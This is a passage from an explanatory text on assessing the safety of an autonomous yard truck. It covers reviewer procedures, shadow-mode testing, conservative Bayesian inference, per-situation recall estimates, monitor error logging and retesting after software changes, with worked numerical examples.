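Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95% overall confidence in a fragment with just seven components would require about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that developers could reach such levels, especially for judgements about future events, and expected a complete case to be harder still. They concluded that credible numbers are very difficult to get, but they still recommend methods like Assurance 2.0 because trying to produce the numbers improves the safety case. They also recommend that people from outside the developer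 search for defeaters.

This suggests using confidence figures to decide which evidence to collect next, but not approving the truck merely because their total exceeds some threshold. The failure probability is different because it is part of the claim and is supported by test data. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recommend that any number the decision depends on be part of the claim, with its own evidence.

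### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer's job is to check the case, not to write it again, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors may commission their own analyses. An independent reviewer of the truck could proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the results, write down the decision. This includes the yard, the period of use, the target, the confidence required and the doubts that would be unacceptable.
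2. Check the logic without the numbers. Confirm that the formula includes every route to harm and that each term has a claim behind it. If a step is missing, return the case to the makers.
3. Check the evidence for each claim. It must come from the installed version of the software, and it should have been unlikely if the claim were false.
4. Search for defeaters with people who did not build the truck. Ask one of them to argue that the truck is unsafe. Record each defeater as refuted, open or accepted as a residual doubt.
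5. For each doubt that remains, estimate how many demands it affects and how badly the truck could perform on them. Note which claims would fail together.
6. Add the doubts, then vary the weakest figures. If a plausible change would reverse the decision, ask for more evidence on that point instead of debating the figure.
7. Accept, restrict or reject, and give the reasons in writing. Report the claimed failure probability, the confidence in it and the worst plausible case separately.

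| Decision | When it is justified | Example for the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Every claim has support, no defeater is open, and the remaining doubts together are tolerable | The lidar channel handles 43 varied hard cases, and the makers resolve the objections about low sun and dark clothing |
| Restrict | The open doubts concern conditions or exposure that someone can reliably limit | The doubts concern low sun, and the yard can park the truck at those hours |
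| Reject | A doubt affects the evidence for all conditions, or nobody could enforce the necessary restriction | The 20,000 encounters used a different version of the detector |

The truck does not qualify for acceptance, because the lidar channel has been tested on only 12 of the 43 hard cases it needs. A restriction might be possible, since the encounters also tested the whole truck and put an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 on its failure probability within the design domain. Undetected use outside the domain adds an estimated 2 in 10,000 if the lidar gets no credit there, and the reserve for shared parts adds 0.2 in 10,000. The total of 3.7 in 10,000 is too high for 50 demands a year. But with 13 demands a year, the truck would strike about 13 × 0.00037 = 0.0048 people a year, just within the yearly target of 0.005.

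The reviewer could therefore allow the truck to run if fences ensure that people enter its path no more than 13 times a year. Until the makers resolve those two defeaters, the truck would also have to stay parked in low sun, and everyone in the yard would have to wear a reflective vest. The fences would have made human-driven trucks safer too, so the owner should be clear that the comparison is with the yard before it had fences.

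These figures still depend on judgements about out-of-scope use and on how well the encounters match the yard. For the first few months, the reviewer could require an attendant with a stop button, who would be likely to step in before an unexpected weakness injured someone. The permission should end on a fixed date unless the makers have supplied the missing lidar cases by then.

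## Updating the assessment from operation and after model changes

The yard truck has completed 20,000 test encounters without a dangerous failure. If it completes another 10,000 without one, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure probability, which just meets the target for demands within the operational design domain. A hundred working trucks would have that many encounters with people in two years, but those people would bear the risk of the test. The makers therefore need ways to collect evidence in real yards before anyone's safety depends on the detector.

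### Shadow mode, supervision and staged release

In shadow mode, a new function receives real sensor data and makes decisions but does not control the vehicle. A human driver or an older system drives, and engineers later compare that driving with the new function's decisions. *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* (Evans, 2018) reports on Tesla's use of the method. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* accepts it as a way to keep unfinished software safe during road tests.

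The truck's makers could put their sensors and software on a hundred human-driven trucks. If people step in front of each truck 50 times a year, the makers would get 5,000 encounters a year without adding any risk.

The real truck's position can diverge from that of the virtual truck, which the software controls. If the software would have braked two seconds before the driver did, the real truck ends up further forward than the virtual one, and its camera films a scene that the software would never have met. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) handles this problem by converting the positions of detected objects to the virtual vehicle's viewpoint and by giving each virtual vehicle a limited lifetime. The problem is smaller when engineers test only the detection. The research project page *Verification and validation* describes such a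 test of software that detects lane markings.

Shadow mode cannot test the brakes or show how people behave around a driverless truck. It can also miss the worst cases. If the driver and the detector both overlook someone who steps back just in time, nothing in the log marks the event.

In supervised operation, the truck drives itself while an attendant holds a stop button. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, advise against measuring safety by how often the attendant presses it. The count also depends on the attendant, who may be nervous and press the button when there is no danger, or inattentive and miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the automation improves, attendants may trust it more and pay less attention, so interventions can become rarer because they miss more dangers, and not only because the truck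 drives more safely.

A falling trend in interventions is also limited as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted forecasting models to 51 months of data from the robotaxi company Waymo. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe, because the latest update may have made it worse and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.

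Staged release starts with a few trucks in easy conditions and expands as long as the safety record stays clean. The first stage needs its own safety argument, because a clean record afterwards cannot justify the risk people faced during that stage. For the yard truck, the first stage could be the fenced yard with an attendant and at most 13 demands a year.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule uses only the test record. Bayesian inference also uses what the assessor believed beforehand, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure probability. Few assessors can justify one, and when a system has never failed, the result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution they choose.

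In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then gives the least favourable result across every distribution consistent with those beliefs.

As an invented example, suppose that before seeing any encounters, a reviewer is 90% sure that the truck fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The reviewer wants 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts all the belief in two places:

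- It puts 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest failure probability that the stated belief allows.
- It puts 10% just above 1 in 10,000. There the claim is false by the narrowest margin, and a run of successes does least to expose it.

After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence of 0.9, ε is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1 in 10,000. With n = 8,300, the result is 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.044) = 0.95.

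| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free demands needed | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 20,000 demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 8,300 | 98% |
| 50% | 32,700 | 86% |
| 10% | 57,100 | 40% |

The prior belief reduces the testing needed below the ordinary method's 30,000 demands only if the reviewer is at least 56% sure of it.

Based on the first row, the reviewer could accept the truck's failure probability today. But the 90% belief that the truck is ten times better than its target has to come from evidence other than the 20,000 encounters, or the calculation would count them twice. The truck has little such evidence. The only results for its lidar channel on hard cases come from those same encounters, so the belief would be mostly unsupported.

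No number of successes will support a claim stricter than 1 in 100,000 here, because the reviewer has stated no belief about lower failure probabilities. Suppose the reviewer accepts that worn brakes alone rule out a failure probability below 1 in a million. With 90% prior confidence, one dangerous failure then raises the required number of demands from 8,300 to about 54,000. The increase is this large because the method assumes that a good truck may be extremely good, which would make a failure very unlikely.

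### The results for autonomous cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to cars that their makers aim to make a hundred times safer than human drivers. They took the human rate as 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, and calculated how many miles without a fatal event would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Method | Miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
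| Classical statistics, as in a well-known RAND study | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the makers' goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% sure beforehand | 476 million |

After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely requires only 1.15 billion miles.

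The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles therefore depends on a clean record and a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reason could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Conventional verification works better for a subsystem's logic than for its sensing, as the truck's lidar channel shows.

They also warn that a conservative choice for one question can be optimistic for another. The distribution that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who uses the first distribution to estimate the expected failure rate will underestimate the risk.

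The method is conservative about the assessor's beliefs but not about the statistical model, which assumes that the outcomes of different miles or demands are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that after very long runs without a failure, independence can be the most optimistic assumption consistent with those beliefs.

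### How quickly to expand

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use conservative Bayesian inference to control a staged release. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted limit. Vehicles doing limited tasks on protected sites, such as trucks in an open mine, are among the easier cases they consider.

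Suppose an owner is 90% sure beforehand that the trucks will never fail dangerously, and accepts a 5% chance of a mishap before the next review. (These figures are invented and do not come from Bishop and colleagues.) After 1,000 demands without a failure, the owner could allow about 3,100 more demands before the review, even in the least favourable case. An owner who was only 50% sure could allow about 200 more.

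The time until the next review depends on the size of the fleet. Twenty trucks with 50 demands a year each would use up 3,100 demands in about three years, and sixty trucks would use them up in about one year. An owner who triples the fleet therefore has to bring the next review forward.

### Separate estimates for each situation

A single failure rate assumes that the mix of conditions stays the same. *CUBICS*, a method that Herd, Kelly and Trapp published in August 2026, instead divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps an estimate for each. It expresses the estimates in subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. For a detector that has found r people and missed s:

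belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The expected recall is the share of people that the detector is expected to find. It equals the belief plus a fraction of the uncertainty, and this fraction is a starting assumption, here one half.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on a YOLOv12 object detector. They trained it on BDD100K, a large set of road images labelled with weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in about 10,000 validation images it detected.

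| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The pooled estimate of 65% hides the poor result in fog. Weighting the separate estimates by how often each situation occurred also gives 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty (0.0017 compared with 0.00008). Both uncertainties are much smaller than the gap between 65% overall and 25% in fog, so the breakdown by situation is much more useful than the corrected total.

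Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a shortage of data. But if the 22 people were independent cases, a 95% interval for the recall would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the daytime figure. A more serious concern is that the 22 people may come from a handful of images and so not be independent.

The method can divide a new field observation between situations. If the truck computes an 80% probability that the air is clear and a 20% probability that it is foggy, a missed person adds 0.8 of a miss to the clear estimate and 0.2 to the foggy one. Mistakes about the weather make the results less useful. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned clear-day results to the foggy situation, even small amounts visibly raised its estimate.

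The experiment covers one component, and Herd and colleagues leave combining several for later work, so the method does not yet show how often a detector, a monitor and a lidar channel fail together. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones. If the truck's makers retrained the detector and kept adding to the old counts, the estimate would not describe either the old detector or the new one.

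Five kinds of weather, three light levels and four kinds of clothing make 60 combinations, and the truck's 40 misses are too few to assess each one separately. The makers would do better to separate only the few conditions they have a physical reason to worry about, such as low sun and dark, wet clothing.

### What the logs must record

Field data is often less detailed than the calculation requires. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examined logs that record a monitor's errors but not whether each was a false alarm or a missed hazard. They found that such logs can lead to optimistic claims even when the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference.

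A simplified, invented example shows why. A good monitor makes one error in 10,000 decisions. Nearly all of its errors are false alarms, and it misses a hazard only once in a million decisions. A bad monitor makes one error in 1,000 decisions, and half of its errors are missed hazards. The assessor is 90% sure that the monitor is good, and then the monitor makes an error.

| What the log shows | How strongly the error favours the bad monitor | Confidence that the monitor is good |
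| --- | --- | --- |
| An error of unknown type | 10 to 1 | 47% |
| A false alarm | 5 to 1 | 64% |
| A missed hazard | 500 to 1 | 2% |

An assessor who sees only "one error" stays at 47% when the truth may call for 2%.

Salako and Muhammad calculated the effect of missing labels for the type of error on the assessment of a monitor with an extremely strict target. Their assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor errs on no more than about 1 classification in 9 billion. The missing labels make no difference until an error occurs. In one of their cases, the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who knows the type of error then needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to return to 95% confidence. When the type is unknown, the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number.

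Confidence in a monitor may never return after an error if the assessor's beliefs leave open that a good monitor never makes that type of error. A single such error rules out that this monitor is one of those, and no later run of successes can reverse that. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence, for instance from similar monitors, that each type of error has some minimum probability.

The targets in this study are illustrative and far stricter than those for the truck, so the truck's makers should not expect factors of a thousand. Whatever the factor, if the log contains two errors of unknown type, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false alarms, for two missed hazards and for one of each, then reports the lowest.

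Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, operating conditions and sensor data for each decision, so that someone can later judge whether the decision was right under a rule fixed in advance. In a large American field trial of connected cars, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts then classified the alerts as valid, false or missed.

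It is harder to judge whether an alarm was needed than whether silence was safe. If the monitor stays silent and the truck drives on, the recording shows whether that was safe. If an alarm slows the truck and nobody gets hurt, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the alarm. That reconstruction can be wrong, and the calculation does not account for this.

The standard for counting failures should also stay fixed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example in which operators let a learned perception system run further outside its limits before disengaging it. The safety measure should still count failures against the original limit. If the yard manager makes the truck's monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, the log should keep counting the people whom the original setting would have flagged in time, so that the looser setting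 doesn't make the record look clean.

### What to retest after a change

Test results belong to one combination of software, hardware and site. Because even a better controller can weaken its monitor, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the controller invalidates the estimate of the monitor's coverage. For the truck, the rules could be:

| Change | Measure again | What may carry over |
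| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector retrained or compressed differently | Misses, monitor coverage, the lidar on the new hard cases, the whole truck | Brake tests, proof of the stop logic, recordings that the developers did not use for training |
| Monitor or its threshold | Coverage, timing and false alarms, the lidar on the misses it no longer flags, the whole truck | The detector's miss rate, if its speed is unchanged |
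| Lidar or its rules | Ordinary and hard cases, false stops, the whole truck | The count of unflagged misses |
| Computer, operating system or drivers | Outputs and timing on recorded encounters, hangs, the watchdog | Earlier results, if outputs and timing match under full load |
| Camera or its mounting | Everything that depends on the picture | Lidar and brake tests |
| Brakes, load or top speed | Stopping distance, and which detections and alarms still come in time | Detections and alarms that still leave enough time |
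| Site or season | The number and mix of demands, out-of-scope use, the human baseline | Results for each condition, reweighted for the new mix |

Reweighting can change the estimated rate of unflagged misses a great deal. If 9 of the 12 unflagged misses came from the 5% of encounters in low sun, a yard where 20% of demands occur in low sun would have a rate of about 0.0019, three times the measured 0.0006.

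### Carrying over a clean record

A record for the whole truck is harder to reuse because it does not show which part prevented each accident. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) ask how sure the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse than the old. They object to the usual choice between reusing all of the earlier record and discarding it.

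In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They report that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. This figure is only a rough guide, because the rise in confidence they report, from 0.844 to 0.899, looks more like the effect of several hundred summer scenarios. Either way, the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. They leave changes to the vehicle itself for later work.

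Zhao and colleagues cover both a new city and a new version of the software. Their least favourable distribution has three parts:

- The old and new versions both meet the makers' goal.
- Both fail slightly too often.
- The old version almost never fails, but the new one fails slightly too often.

A long clean record for the old version is evidence against the second possibility but not the third. Beyond a certain length, the record makes the third relatively more likely, so the new version needs more testing.

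If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in the second city as in the first, the 69 million miles driven without a death in the first city are enough for the second. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs another 19 million miles in the second city, and one who is 80% confident needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The second city can require more miles because the assessment of the first began with a strong belief about the car's safety there, while the calculation for the second uses only the weaker belief that the car is at least as safe there as in the first.

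The same formula gives these results for a truck with 30,000 failure-free encounters before a change, if the reviewer had a justified 90% prior belief in 1 failure in 100,000:

| Confidence that the change made the truck no less safe | New failure-free encounters needed |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 5,600 |
| 90% | 13,500 |
| 80% | 22,400 |

Reviewers should be wary of the first row, where an opinion replaces all new testing. An opinion at that level may be reasonable for a new paint colour on the truck, but for a retrained detector it is reasonable only if the makers have tested the detector's effect on the monitor and the lidar channel. A reviewer who cannot justify either belief has to ask for 30,000 new encounters.

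### Reaching 30,000 encounters

At 100 staged crossings a day, the makers could complete the missing 10,000 in 100 working days. If the truck fails once during them, the bound after 30,000 crossings will be about 1.6 in 10,000, which misses the target.

Suppose that after 6,000 of the new crossings, the developers install a retrained detector that misses 30 people where the old one missed 40. The remaining 4,000 crossings also pass without a failure. The 30,000 total encounters are now split between two versions of the truck. The old version has 26,000, which give a bound of about 1.2 in 10,000, and the new version has 4,000, which give a bound of 7.5 in 10,000. Neither bound meets the target, even though the new detector is probably better.

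The makers can recover part of the old record by replaying the first 26,000 encounters through the new detector on the truck's own computer. Suppose the new detector misses 10 people whom the old one found. The recordings can't show whether the lidar channel would have stopped the truck for those 10, because the truck had already begun to brake for them and may never have come close enough to trigger the lidar rules. The makers would have to stage those crossings again with the new version, in the same clothing and light, and check that the truck stops each time. It would be simpler to freeze the software until the count is complete and keep the better detector for the next release.
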